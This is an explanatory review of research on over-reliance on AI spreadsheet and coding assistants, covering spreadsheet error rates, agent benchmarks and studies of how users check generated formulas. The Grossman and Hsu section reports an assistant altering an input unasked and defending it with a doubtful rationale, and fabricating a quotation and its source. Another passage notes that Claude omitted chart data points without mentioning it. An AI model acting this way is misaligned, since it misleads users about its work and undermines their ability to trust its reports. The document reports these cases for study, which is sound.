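# Over-reliance on AI assistants in end-user programming: what studies of spreadsheet and code explanation tools have found

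## End-user programming, AI assistants and how over-reliance is measured

End-user programming is programming that people do for their own use, such as when an accountant builds a budget in Excel or a biologist writes a short script to clean up a table of measurements. Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, contrasts it with software development, where the programmers usually will not use the system themselves, and notes that end-user programmers typically have very little or no formal training in programming. The term also covers people who commission such a program without writing it. AI assistants have made that easy. They are tools built on language models that write or explain formulas and code on request, so a user can describe a calculation in ordinary English and receive the formula.

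When an assistant writes the formula, the user's main task becomes judging it. A user who accepts a wrong formula over-relies on the assistant. Researchers study this by giving people generated formulas or code, some of it faulty, and recording what they accept, which mistakes they notice and what they can explain afterwards about how the code works. These studies build on older research showing that people judged spreadsheets poorly, including their own, long before language models wrote formulas.

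### Values in view, formulas out of sight

A spreadsheet formula is a small program. The formula =SUM(B6:E6) makes Excel add up the numbers in cells B6 to E6, and add them again whenever one of them changes. The cell displays only the result. To see the formula, the user has to select the cell, and Excel then displays that one formula in a bar above the sheet.

*ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018), which describes a program that searches spreadsheets for faulty formulas, gives a real example. A timesheet lists the hours for four weeks in columns B to E, with a total for each row in column F. The formula in F6 adds all four weeks, but the formulas in the five rows below it leave out week 4. Row 7 has 17.83 hours in week 4, so its total is 53.50 instead of 71.33. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because each total is a believable number under the right heading. A reader could catch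 the fault by adding up one of those five rows on a calculator, or by clicking on F6 and F7 to compare their formulas. The comparison could still mislead the reader, because the correct formula is the one that differs from the other five.

Barowy and colleagues say such errors are common because formulas are easy to copy. Dragging a formula down a column takes a second and copies any error in it, while checking the copies by hand takes longer as the sheet grows.

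### Errors and overconfidence before AI

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent decades collecting experiments and audits on spreadsheet error. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) pooled 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and found errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. This is similar to the error rate of professional programmers, who make mistakes in roughly 2% to 4% of their lines of code. But cells feed into other cells, so an error in one can carry through a chain of formulas. If each of N formulas is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)^N. At 3.9% per cell, that chance is 63% for a chain of 25 formulas and 98% for 100.

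Auditors found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets that they inspected intensively, often for several days each. An earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), reports errors in only 24% of 367 audited spreadsheets, but notes that most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch most errors. The 94% figure therefore looks more accurate for large workbooks, though it includes errors of every size. In *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), figures from two spreadsheet auditors whom Panko interviewed suggest that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors.

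People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, according to Panko's 2016 review, the average participant found 60% of the errors, and the rate fell steeply for subtler ones. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a workbook and logged every cell that participants selected. Thirteen professionals corrected 72% of the errors, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. The share of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. This is a correlation, and more skilled people may simply inspect more cells, but it fits the obvious explanation that people don't find errors in formulas they never open. People also miss errors in formulas they do open. One formula tested spending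 against a limit of 7,000 when the instructions on the sheet gave 70,000, and although nearly all the professionals looked at it twice, only 38% fixed it.

People who build spreadsheets believe their work is sound. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 35 business students each build a two-year income statement alone and then estimate the probability that they had made an error. The average estimate was 18%, but 86% of the students had made one. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

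A second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students built two spreadsheets, an income statement and a bid for building a wall. Before they began, 28 of them read that 80% of earlier students had got the first task wrong and 40% the second. The warning raised their average estimate of their own chance of error to 56%, compared with 37% in the unwarned group. They also did better, though only 25% got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the unwarned students. This improvement is likely but not firmly established, because the difference (z = 1.78) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-tailed test. Across both groups, the average estimate of the chance of error fell from 49% before the work to 38% after it. Panko attributes this fall to people catching some errors as they work, which gives them the impression that they have caught them all.

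Two other results reported in the same paper are relevant to AI-written spreadsheets. The students estimated a 12.5% chance of error in a single cell, which would imply a 99.6% chance of at least one error across the income statement's 42 formulas. Their estimates for the whole spreadsheet were far lower, so they were evidently not combining the small risks. Panko also cites a 1996 study by Reithel and colleagues, in which people had markedly more confidence in long, well-formatted spreadsheets than in short or untidy ones, although longer spreadsheets offer more room for error. Language models always supply neat formatting.

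For two decades, the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), an association of researchers and practitioners, has collected cases in which such errors went uncaught. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 of these incidents from 1995 to 2026. Wrong formulas caused 35, wrongly entered data 19, and mistakes in moving or sorting data 17. In 2024, a single mistyped date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential finding on public debt from a spreadsheet whose averaging formula left out five countries, the same kind of error as in the timesheet. Another 32 incidents did not necessarily involve a wrong number. In one, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence file exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants. The collection contains only failures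 that became public, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### From suggested formulas to spreadsheet agents

The first assistants based on language models produced one formula or one snippet of code at a time. Sarkar reproduces some of their failures. A tool built on OpenAI's Codex model was given a table of past Super Bowls and asked how many New Orleans had won. Its code counted the games that New Orleans had *hosted*, ran without errors and returned a number. Another tool, asked for all rows with a value below 40 and all rows with a value above 53, generated code for only the first condition. Today's models would rarely fail on requests this simple, but the type of failure is still instructive because in both cases valid code answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked.

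By late 2026 the typical product is a spreadsheet agent, an assistant that carries out several steps in a workbook by itself and edits the cells directly. Microsoft's *Agent Mode in Excel for desktop apps* (2025) describes a Copilot mode that builds and edits workbooks in multiple steps and lets eligible customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Microsoft has since added its own model to Excel, and Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* rates it on a par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. Anthropic released a test version of its add-in, Claude for Excel, in October 2025 and opened it to ordinary paying subscribers in January 2026. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* lists pivot tables, charts, conditional formatting and data validation among the things the add-in can edit. OpenAI offers a similar add-in, ChatGPT for Excel.

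Users have much more to check when an agent edits a workbook than when an assistant suggests a single formula. The tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2, a test of agents on business workbooks, involve an average of nearly 12 sheets and 594 changed cells.

### How reliable the tools are

The best agents now get most short, well-defined spreadsheet tasks right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *SpreadsheetBench*, collected 912 real questions from online Excel forums, such as how to extract part of a text from every cell in a column. In July 2026, Sigurðarson reported in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.25% on a verified set of 400 of these tasks. Sigurðarson writes for the agent's maker, GRID, but the result is listed on the benchmark's official leaderboard.

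Whole workbooks are harder. When SpreadsheetBench 2 appeared, the top score was 35%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) also reports a trial of four commercial spreadsheet products on 30 of the tasks. On this small sample, Claude for Excel did best of the four, but none of them outperformed plain models running in the researchers' own set-up.

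The most demanding recent test is *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026). It gave more than 20 agents, including Claude for Excel, 101 tasks that start from a list of inputs and instructions and end in a finished financial workbook. The hardest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks, but a pass required every numerical answer to be right and near-complete compliance with a long list of rules on layout, labelling and ease of maintenance. When only the numerical answers were scored, the top agents largely solved the easy tasks, and the best score was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty and above and 45% on the hard ones.

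Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the faulty attempts resulted from misread instructions or a lack of professional judgement. In the test, some agents' workbooks paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. Each formula in such a workbook can work as the agent intended, so a user who checks formulas one by one may find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the user has to remember what they asked for and know roughly what the wage bill should be.

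Built-in checks helped less than a user might expect. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks in which a master cell read "OK" although some of the checks it summarized had broken. In one workbook, from Grok 4.6, the master cell counted how many checks displayed the word "FAIL". Checks that crashed displayed an Excel error code instead, so the master cell did not count them.

Similar results come from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), where Claude Fable 5.1 led in October with 76.67%. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of spreadsheet models that were fully correct. Workbooks that the agent built from scratch passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. According to Vals AI, the gap arises because a formula passes if it points at the right cells, even if an error in one of those cells makes its value wrong.

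Agents also vary from one run to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes an August test in which models attempted each of 80 questions on real spreadsheets and documents five times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, was right on all five attempts for 54% of the questions. Seeing an agent do a job correctly once is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it will do so again.

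Two business-school researchers, Grossman and Hsu (2026), report better results in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*. In spring 2026 they gave the add-in five business problems and compared the results with solutions they knew to be right. One was the wall bid from Panko's warning experiment, which Claude Opus 4.7 got right. In tests a year earlier, described in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) had found a tool based on ChatGPT-4o sometimes excellent and sometimes poor on the same task. The Opus and Sonnet models also built correct spreadsheets for the other problems. The wall bid is a common classroom exercise, so familiarity may have helped, but one of the other problems had never been given to students. The results differ from the 16% on MBABench-2.0 mostly because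 the size of the tasks and the marking standards differ. These problem statements ran from 130 to about 1,400 words, and Grossman himself needed half a day for the longest.

On the longest, Opus changed one of the input values, which altered the answer only in the sixth significant digit. When the researchers asked about the change, Opus replied that it improved the numerical stability of the calculation. Grossman, an expert in optimisation, did not believe this, but the researchers could not rule it out without a separate investigation. They remark that someone without that expertise "might nod their head and think they learned something." On another occasion the assistant supplied a quotation from a technology website, then admitted when questioned that it had made up both the words and the source. Grossman and Hsu conclude that the tool is a large gain for experienced analysts but of questionable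 value to beginners, who cannot evaluate what it gives them. They did not test any beginners, so their conclusion about beginners is a judgement rather than a finding.

Thorne and Collins expect AI to change the pattern of errors as well as their number. A person who types twenty formulas may get one wrong. An assistant that misinterprets the request may put the same wrong formula in all twenty cells, so the results are consistent with one another, like the five wrong totals in the timesheet.

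### Over-reliance and related terms

*Over-reliance* means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. Its opposite, *under-reliance*, means rejecting correct output. The user then redoes work unnecessarily or replaces a correct formula with a faulty one.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than one's own checking or contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not point to it. In the timesheet, this happens if the assistant reports no problems and the user therefore never opens F7. The master cell that reads "OK" despite a set of broken checks can lead to the same error. A *commission error* is following a tool's bad advice. If the assistant flags F6 as different from its neighbours and recommends changing it to match them, a user who agrees makes the last correct total wrong.

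Researchers hope to see *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand. Given the figures above, a calibrated user would accept a short text-extraction formula after a quick look but check a ten-year company valuation line by line, even if the same model had produced both.

### What studies measure

Studies of over-reliance measure several different things, and much confusion comes from treating one as a stand-in for another.

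- *Stated trust* is what users say in a questionnaire, for instance how far they agree that the assistant is dependable.
- *Acceptance* is what they do: whether they keep the output, edit it or throw it away.
- *Error detection* is whether they notice a fault when there is one.
- *Comprehension* is what they can show they know about a program by predicting what it will do, explaining it or changing its behaviour.

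A user can be high on one of these and low on another. Someone may say that they distrust the assistant but accept its formula anyway because a deadline is near. Another user may accept a correct formula without knowing how it works, which is not over-reliance but leaves them unable to adapt it when the data change. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, 46% of the professionals noticed that a formula referring to another sheet was wrong and then replaced it with another wrong formula, so detecting an error did not mean understanding it. *Confidence* is how sure a user says they are of a judgement, and Panko's students showed that it can differ widely from accuracy. An *explanation*, meaning a description in words or intermediate results of what the code does or why, might raise any of these without raising the others.

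Studies usually compare two groups of users with one of two statistics. *Cohen's d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, so d = 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The *odds ratio* is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. In Panko's warning experiment, 7 of 28 warned students and 2 of 27 unwarned students got both spreadsheets right, which gives an odds ratio of (7/21) ÷ (2/25), or about 4.2.

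For someone who uses the finished spreadsheet, the figure of most interest is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It depends on the assistant as well as the user. Let p be the assistant's accuracy, r the rate at which users accept right outputs and w the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Of all outputs, a proportion pr is right and accepted, and a proportion (1 − p)w is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

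(1 − p)w / [pr + (1 − p)w]

In a hypothetical case, an assistant writes 1,000 formulas and gets 90% of them right (p = 0.9). Its users accept 95% of the right ones (r = 0.95) and 60% of the wrong ones (w = 0.6).

| | Right formulas | Wrong formulas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Rejected | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 accepted formulas, 60 (6.6%) are wrong. If the users had accepted every formula without checking, 10% would have been wrong, so checking reduced the error rate by about a third, but it also led them to reject 45 correct formulas. If users accept right and wrong outputs at the same rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 1 − p, and checking does not lower it, however long it takes.

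The same relation is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted output is wrong equal (1 − p)/p multiplied by w/r. The first factor depends on the assistant and the second on the user. Experimenters often fix the first factor, for example by making half of the outputs wrong to get enough errors to study. The share of bad formulas that users accept in such an experiment is a poor guide to the share in an office where the assistant is right nine times in ten. The rates r and w apply better to other settings, but only if they don't change with p, and people may well check less when a tool is almost always right.

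## How users check generated formulas and analyses

Suppose a small company keeps its orders in a spreadsheet, with customer names in column A and amounts in column B. The owner asks an assistant for the total of all orders from Acme. The assistant writes =SUMIF(A2:A4,"Acme",B2:B4), which adds the amounts in column B for rows where the cell in column A contains exactly "Acme". The result is 1,200.

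| Row | Customer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Acme" | 700 |
| 3 | "Acme" | 500 |
| 4 | "Acme " | 300 |

The name in row 4 has a space after it that isn't visible on the screen. "Acme " does not exactly match "Acme", so the formula leaves out the third order. The total the owner wanted is 1,500. Whether the owner notices the error depends on which check they make.

| Check | What the owner finds | Exposes the error? |
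|---|---|---|
| Look at the total | 1,200, a believable amount | No |
| See whether the formula runs | No error code | No |
| Read the formula | Right columns, right rows, right name | Only if the owner suspects stray spaces |
| Read a description of the formula | It adds the amounts for Acme, as requested | No |
| Ask for a second formula, using SUMIFS | 1,200 again | No |
| Try the formula on invented, cleanly typed rows | The right total | No |
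| Change 700 to 800 | The total rises to 1,300, as it should | No |
| Change 300 to 400 | The total stays at 1,200 | Yes |
| Count the matching rows with COUNTIF | 2, although the sheet lists three orders | Yes |
| Add up the three amounts by hand | 1,500 | Yes |

The successful checks compare the formula's result with something the owner knows independently of it, such as the number of Acme orders. With three rows this takes seconds. With 3,000 rows, the owner could calculate a total for each customer on the company's own list, then compare the sum of those totals with the total of column B. The column B total would be 300 higher. This check would miss the error if the assistant compiled the customer list from column A, because the list would then include "Acme" and "Acme " as two customers and the sums would agree. The only clue would be a name that seems to appear twice.

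### From the request to a first look

*GridBook*, by Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues, is an early study of how people handle generated formulas. It presents a spreadsheet in which the user types a request in ordinary English into a cell and receives a formula. The tool predates today's assistants and used a deep-learning parser much weaker than a current language model. Twenty data analysts, all new to the tool, used it to explore data.

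Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues report in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* that the analysts often had to reword a request several times because it was ambiguous or contained terms that did not appear in the data. Two of the paper's writers helped design GridBook. After GridBook produced a formula, the analysts could see their request, the formula and the result together. They relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result, and did not usually read the formula closely or test it. Sarkar and colleagues did not measure how common this was, so it is unclear how many wrong formulas the analysts missed.

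The analysts said the generated formulas were hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language, so they had a reason not to read them. Still, rewording a request until the result looks right is risky because the user will stop at the first plausible answer. In the Acme example, the first answer is already plausible.

*TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds whole tables in small steps to keep users involved. The user first gives feedback on the columns the agent proposes. The agent then adds one feature at a time and offers three possible next steps at every turn. The researchers compared it with a plainer agent in a study of 20 people who build spreadsheets but are not professional software developers. TableTalk reduced the time participants spent thinking about spreadsheet operations by 112 seconds, or 12.6% of total task time. Other spreadsheet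 builders evaluated the resulting workbooks and were 2.3 times more likely to prefer those made with TableTalk.

Evaluators still found formula errors in workbooks made with each agent. Building a workbook step by step gives users more chances to check it, but they can still accept each new column because it looks plausible. The preference ratings don't show whether a workbook is correct, because people also trust neat formatting.

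Liang and colleagues recommend that users always be able to stop an agent or undo its actions, but also be able to turn off the controls for accepting each action. Turning them off makes sense for users who are tired of clicking "accept", but it also removes a point at which they might have looked at the formula.

### Checking the steps, then the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed record of how people check an assistant's work. They watched 22 people who analyse data as part of their jobs at a large software company. Half did most of their analysis in spreadsheets, and 13 described themselves as no more than somewhat comfortable with programming. Each spent about an hour judging answers from Code Interpreter, a 2023 OpenAI tool built on GPT-4 that answered questions about a dataset by writing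 and running Python code.

For every answer, participants could read the code and the assistant's description of its steps. They could also sort and filter tables of the original data, the intermediate results and the final result. They could not ask the assistant follow-up questions. Participants thought aloud as they worked.

In 41 of the 52 checks the researchers recorded, participants started by following the assistant's steps, often glancing at the tables along the way. Their main focus shifted to the data once something looked wrong. In 17 of the 31 cases where participants had noticed a possible problem but not yet settled it, they next examined the data and asked whether the numbers made sense.

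This checking is far more thorough than glancing at a result, but the study's set-up encouraged it. Participants only had to judge the answers. The researchers told them that the assistant might have misread the request or the data, and started everyone on a practice task with a deliberate error. People at work with a deadline and no such warning probably check less.

Even so, participants missed many errors. A rough count from the step-by-step list of checks in Gu and colleagues' appendix shows that participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of faulty answers (72%) and in 6 of the 13 checks of correct answers (46%). These figures don't measure correct verdicts, because the problem someone noticed was not necessarily the real error, and some of the false alarms went away on closer inspection. But in 11 checks of faulty answers the participant noticed nothing wrong, and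 only one of those checks ended because time ran out. The researchers had picked questions that the model tended to get wrong, so the errors may have been subtler than average.

One of the tasks closely resembles the Acme example. The assistant was asked for the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue, and it left out everything listed under "Nivea Men". One participant noticed that the assistant's top five included products rated below 5, even though more than five products in the original table had a rating of 5. They went back through the data and the code, found the second brand name in the tables, and confirmed the error. Another participant realized that the assistant had not considered Nivea Men and filtered the original table to make sure. Without the odd ratings or some knowledge of the brand, the list would have looked correct.

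Common knowledge helped in other tasks too. One participant thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and checked how the assistant had counted them. Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Such checks take almost no time, but they work only when the error produces a result that the user recognizes as odd.

More careful checks could also fail. In one task, the question was how many items bought in November had been returned. "Items" meant distinct products, but the assistant counted units. One participant checked the answer by hand against the original data, but used the assistant's description and code to decide what answer to expect. The check therefore repeated the assistant's misreading, and the participant accepted the wrong answer because the numbers matched.

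In another task, a finance manager wanted to see whether a set of percentages added up to 100, and said that if they did, "I would feel confident just at a glance." They did add up to 100, but the assistant had calculated each language's share of each genre instead of each genre's share of each language. The researchers did not record the participant noticing a problem.

Participants could sometimes check an analysis without knowing Python. One who had never used it worked out how they would answer the question in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the assistant's description and the comments in the code. Others who could not follow the code became less sure of their own judgement, and some relied on the assistant's description instead. It helped most to know common data operations, such as filtering, grouping and averaging, in some form, which people who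 have never analysed data do not.

### Novices rarely ask how the numbers came about

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 adults aged 18 to 30, most of them students, who had no training in data analysis and had never used Excel, Python or similar tools to make charts. Each participant used ChatGPT for three tasks on a dataset about either films or cars. One task was to make a chart that would help a film investor compare genres. Participants had no time limit, and after each task they wrote down three to five conclusions from their charts.

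Across the 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data, mostly by asking ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the values. Even these users therefore relied on ChatGPT to check its own work. The count includes only what participants typed, and some surely looked over their charts without typing anything. But the interviews and ratings fit the same pattern. Although eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's output, participants rarely investigated unless something had visibly gone wrong. On average, they rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93, but their intention to verify it at only 2.93.

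That much confidence in the charts was unwarranted. Of the 178 that ChatGPT produced, 22 were unusable and another 20 were barely usable, supporting little or no interpretation. The average chart had 1.89 design flaws, but the most common were missing units and awkward labels, and a chart with no units can still plot the right numbers. A better measure is that in 26 of the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced an unusable or barely usable chart, the participant wrote down a false conclusion, or both.

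Participants wrote down 11 false conclusions, none of which came from ChatGPT's text. Ten came from badly designed or cluttered charts, which participants had apparently misread. A warning to double-check the assistant's text would not have prevented these ten mistakes.

Some problems were invisible even in a well-drawn chart. Two participants asked for the trend in film budgets and revenues and received line charts that looked almost the same in design but showed opposite trends. One chart plotted the average per film in each year, and the other plotted the yearly total. Both can be correct, since the total can rise while the average falls if studios release more films. ChatGPT had chosen the measure without being asked, and, as in the Acme example, someone who looked only at the result had no reason to be suspicious.

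Participants could not always fix the problems they noticed. They tried 16 times to remove clutter from a chart, and 11 of those attempts failed. One said that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart." People may accept output they aren't happy with partly because asking for a correction could make it worse. ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as a problem. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional.

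Users who took more control did not get better charts. Lee and colleagues divided the sessions into those where participants left the decisions to ChatGPT and those where they specified the design or questioned the output. Charts averaged 1.33 flaws in the first group and 1.59 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the unusable charts came from the second group, some after participants made requests that could not work, such as giving each of 700 items its own colour.

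Chart quality also depended on the model. When the researchers gave the participants' opening requests to other assistants, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.72 flaws per chart and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT on the same requests. Neither Gemini nor Claude produced an unusable chart, but Claude sometimes left out data points without mentioning it, which is harder for a novice to notice than a cluttered chart. No participants used Gemini or Claude, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have checked their charts more or less than ChatGPT's.

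### Is the assistant to blame?

These studies can't establish that AI makes people careless, because none of them measured how carefully the same people would have checked work done without AI. Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had no condition without an assistant. In the TableTalk study, both groups of workbooks came from agents. Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues compared GridBook with ordinary spreadsheets and found no significant difference in time or mental effort, but neither measures how well people check. At least part of the habit of not checking predates AI assistants, since spreadsheet users left many formulas unopened long before assistants wrote them.

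The samples are also small. If 10 of 20 participants do something, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, even assuming a random sample of users, which none of the studies had. The studies are better evidence of the kinds of checks people make, and how those checks fail, than of how common each kind is.

A larger survey suggests that light checking is normal among people who write code for their own use. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts by scientists who had used an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, for a programming task. These scientists had a median of six years' programming experience, so they are not typical spreadsheet users. When they were surveyed in 2025, most were not yet using agents that run and repair the code they write.

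| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a suite of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Respondents may have left out checks they thought not worth mentioning, so the true figures could be higher. Still, the checks most likely to bring in outside evidence are all rare. More and less experienced programmers reported broadly similar checks.

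The survey also asked how confident respondents were in their ability to evaluate the tool's output. This confidence was almost uncorrelated with how many kinds of check they reported (r = 0.05). It correlated more with their confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). A colleague saying they are confident in a generated analysis is therefore poor evidence that they have checked it thoroughly.

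### When a quick look is enough

Light checking can be reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that looking at a chart may be the right way to check a change to its colours or labels, since the user asked only for a change in appearance. Sarkar and colleagues note that spreadsheet users often need a calculation only once and may have no interest in the code behind it. Reading a formula that is probably right also takes time that they could spend on something else.

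A simple calculation makes this case precise. Let q be the chance that a result is still wrong after a quick look, d the chance that a thorough check would catch the error, L the cost of using a wrong result and c the cost of the thorough check. The check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

If 2% of results are still wrong after a quick look, and a ten-minute check would catch half of those errors, the check is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake would outweigh 10 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 1,000 minutes of work, or nearly 17 hours. A quick look is therefore enough for a rough figure in an informal meeting, but a payroll justifies the ten-minute check.

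Users rarely know q, and a quick look at the result can give them the wrong idea of it. A quick look catches errors that produce strange results, such as a negative price or a total in the billions, but misses errors like the missing 300. A user who has caught several absurd results by eye may believe that eyeballing works, even though it has caught only the errors that were easy to see.

People also tend to ask for a calculation because they don't know the answer. The owner who needs the Acme total has at best a vague idea of it, so both 1,200 and 1,500 look reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that when preparing data, a faulty result often looks much like a correct one, and the fact that the code ran "establishes little."

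Users have options besides a glance and a full review of the formula. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between user and assistant from those that bring in independent evidence, such as a known total or a calculation by hand. Asking the assistant to explain its formula and running the formula again are both checks of the first kind. Counting the Acme orders takes no longer than either, and it exposes the error. In the calculation above, a check like this has a small c and a large d, so it is worth making even when the stakes are modest. Several scientists in the survey did something similar, running generated code on a small set of data for which they already knew the answer. This works if the test data are as messy as the real data. Tools such as ColDeco, which break a generated calculation into visible steps, are also meant to reduce the effort of checking.

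Checking the result has another weakness in a spreadsheet, because the formula keeps calculating after the user accepts it. Suppose the three Acme orders had no stray spaces. The formula would have returned 1,500, the owner could have confirmed the total by hand, and accepting the formula would have been right. The next month, a clerk enters a fourth order, types "Acme " with a space at the end, and extends the formula to cover the new row. The total doesn't change. An owner who remembers the earlier check may be less likely to look again.

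## What happens when a tool flags some errors and misses others

Software can search a spreadsheet for suspicious formulas so that the user checks only those instead of every formula. No such tool catches every error, so users still have to decide how carefully to check the cells it leaves unmarked. Users who skip those cells risk omission errors, in which they miss a mistake because the tool didn't flag it.

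Researchers were testing fault-finding aids for spreadsheet users long before language models. In *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003) studied how people behave when they have one. Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel later found that an aid's usefulness depends on what information it gives and how it presents that information. Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2022) review this older work in *Spreadsheet Debugging* and note that it mainly measured whether the tools saved time or helped people find more faults. None of it considered over-reliance, so Mukhtar's team ran an experiment on that.

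### Four of nine faults highlighted

SmellChecker is an add-in for the online version of Excel. It predates today's AI assistants and does not use a language model. It calculates more than 60 properties of each formula, such as how many cells the formula refers to. A machine-learning model trained on spreadsheets with known faults turns these properties into a score between 0 and 1, and the add-in colours every formula that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also colours more correct formulas.

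The test workbook was a real cost estimate from the energy company Enron, with 50 formulas. One formula was already faulty because it left out cells it should have covered. The researchers planted eight more faults and set up SmellChecker to colour four of the nine faults and no correct formulas.

The 59 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They read a short description of the workbook, then added a comment to every cell they thought was faulty. They did not have to repair anything. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

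- The control group had no highlighting.
- The tool-only group had SmellChecker.
- The reminder group had SmellChecker and two warnings. Before starting, they ticked a box to acknowledge that it detects only certain types of fault and that they would not rely on it alone. When they clicked "Finish", a message repeated that it might have missed some faults and let them go back to the workbook.

| Group | People | Faults found, out of 9 | Correct formulas marked as faulty | Minutes spent |
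|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 5.60 (2.78) | 2.40 (2.41) | 11.28 (4.16) |
| Tool only | 20 | 4.05 (0.58) | 0.05 (0.21) | 6.39 (2.73) |
| Tool with reminder | 19 | 6.26 (2.12) | 3.15 (3.13) | 10.85 (5.56) |

The figures are averages, with standard deviations in brackets. People with the tool alone found 1.55 fewer faults than people with no tool (p = 0.023, d = 0.77).

The best evidence of over-reliance is how close together the scores were, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Anyone who marks the four coloured cells and then stops scores exactly 4. With 20 people, a spread that small around an average of 4.05 means at least 13 of them found exactly four faults. If the group had been less skilled, or the tool had confused them, their average would have fallen but their scores would have stayed scattered, as they were in the control group.

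The faults that SmellChecker missed were not too hard to find. There were five of them, so each group of 20 people had 100 chances to catch one. The control group, which worked without the tool, caught at least 32, since it found 112 faults in all and SmellChecker would have coloured at most 80 of those. The tool-only group marked uncoloured formulas only nine times.

The tool-only group also finished in a little over half the time (d = 1.38) and rated the task as easier. On average, they agreed that the tool had helped them locate all the faulty cells, although they had missed more than half.

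### What the reminder changed

People who saw the reminder found 2.21 more faults than those who had only the tool (p < 0.01, d = 1.43), and spent about as long on the task as the control group. They caught at least 43 of the 95 faults that SmellChecker left uncoloured for them. The user manual for both tool groups also mentioned that SmellChecker might miss faults, but this had little visible effect on the tool-only group, so a warning seems to work only if it appears while people are working.

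According to the activity logs, 57% of the reminder group returned to the workbook after the closing message. The others may have ignored it, or may already have searched thoroughly because of the box they had ticked. Since everyone in the group saw both warnings, the experiment can't separate their effects.

The group given the reminder also raised more false alarms, marking an average of 3.10 more correct formulas as faulty than the tool-only group did. The extra marks were still more accurate than random guessing. The reminder added 1.4 false alarms for every extra fault found, whereas choosing at random among the 46 uncoloured formulas, 41 of which were correct, would have produced about eight for every fault. In the experiment a false alarm only led to a comment, but in a working spreadsheet a user might "fix" the correct formula and break it.

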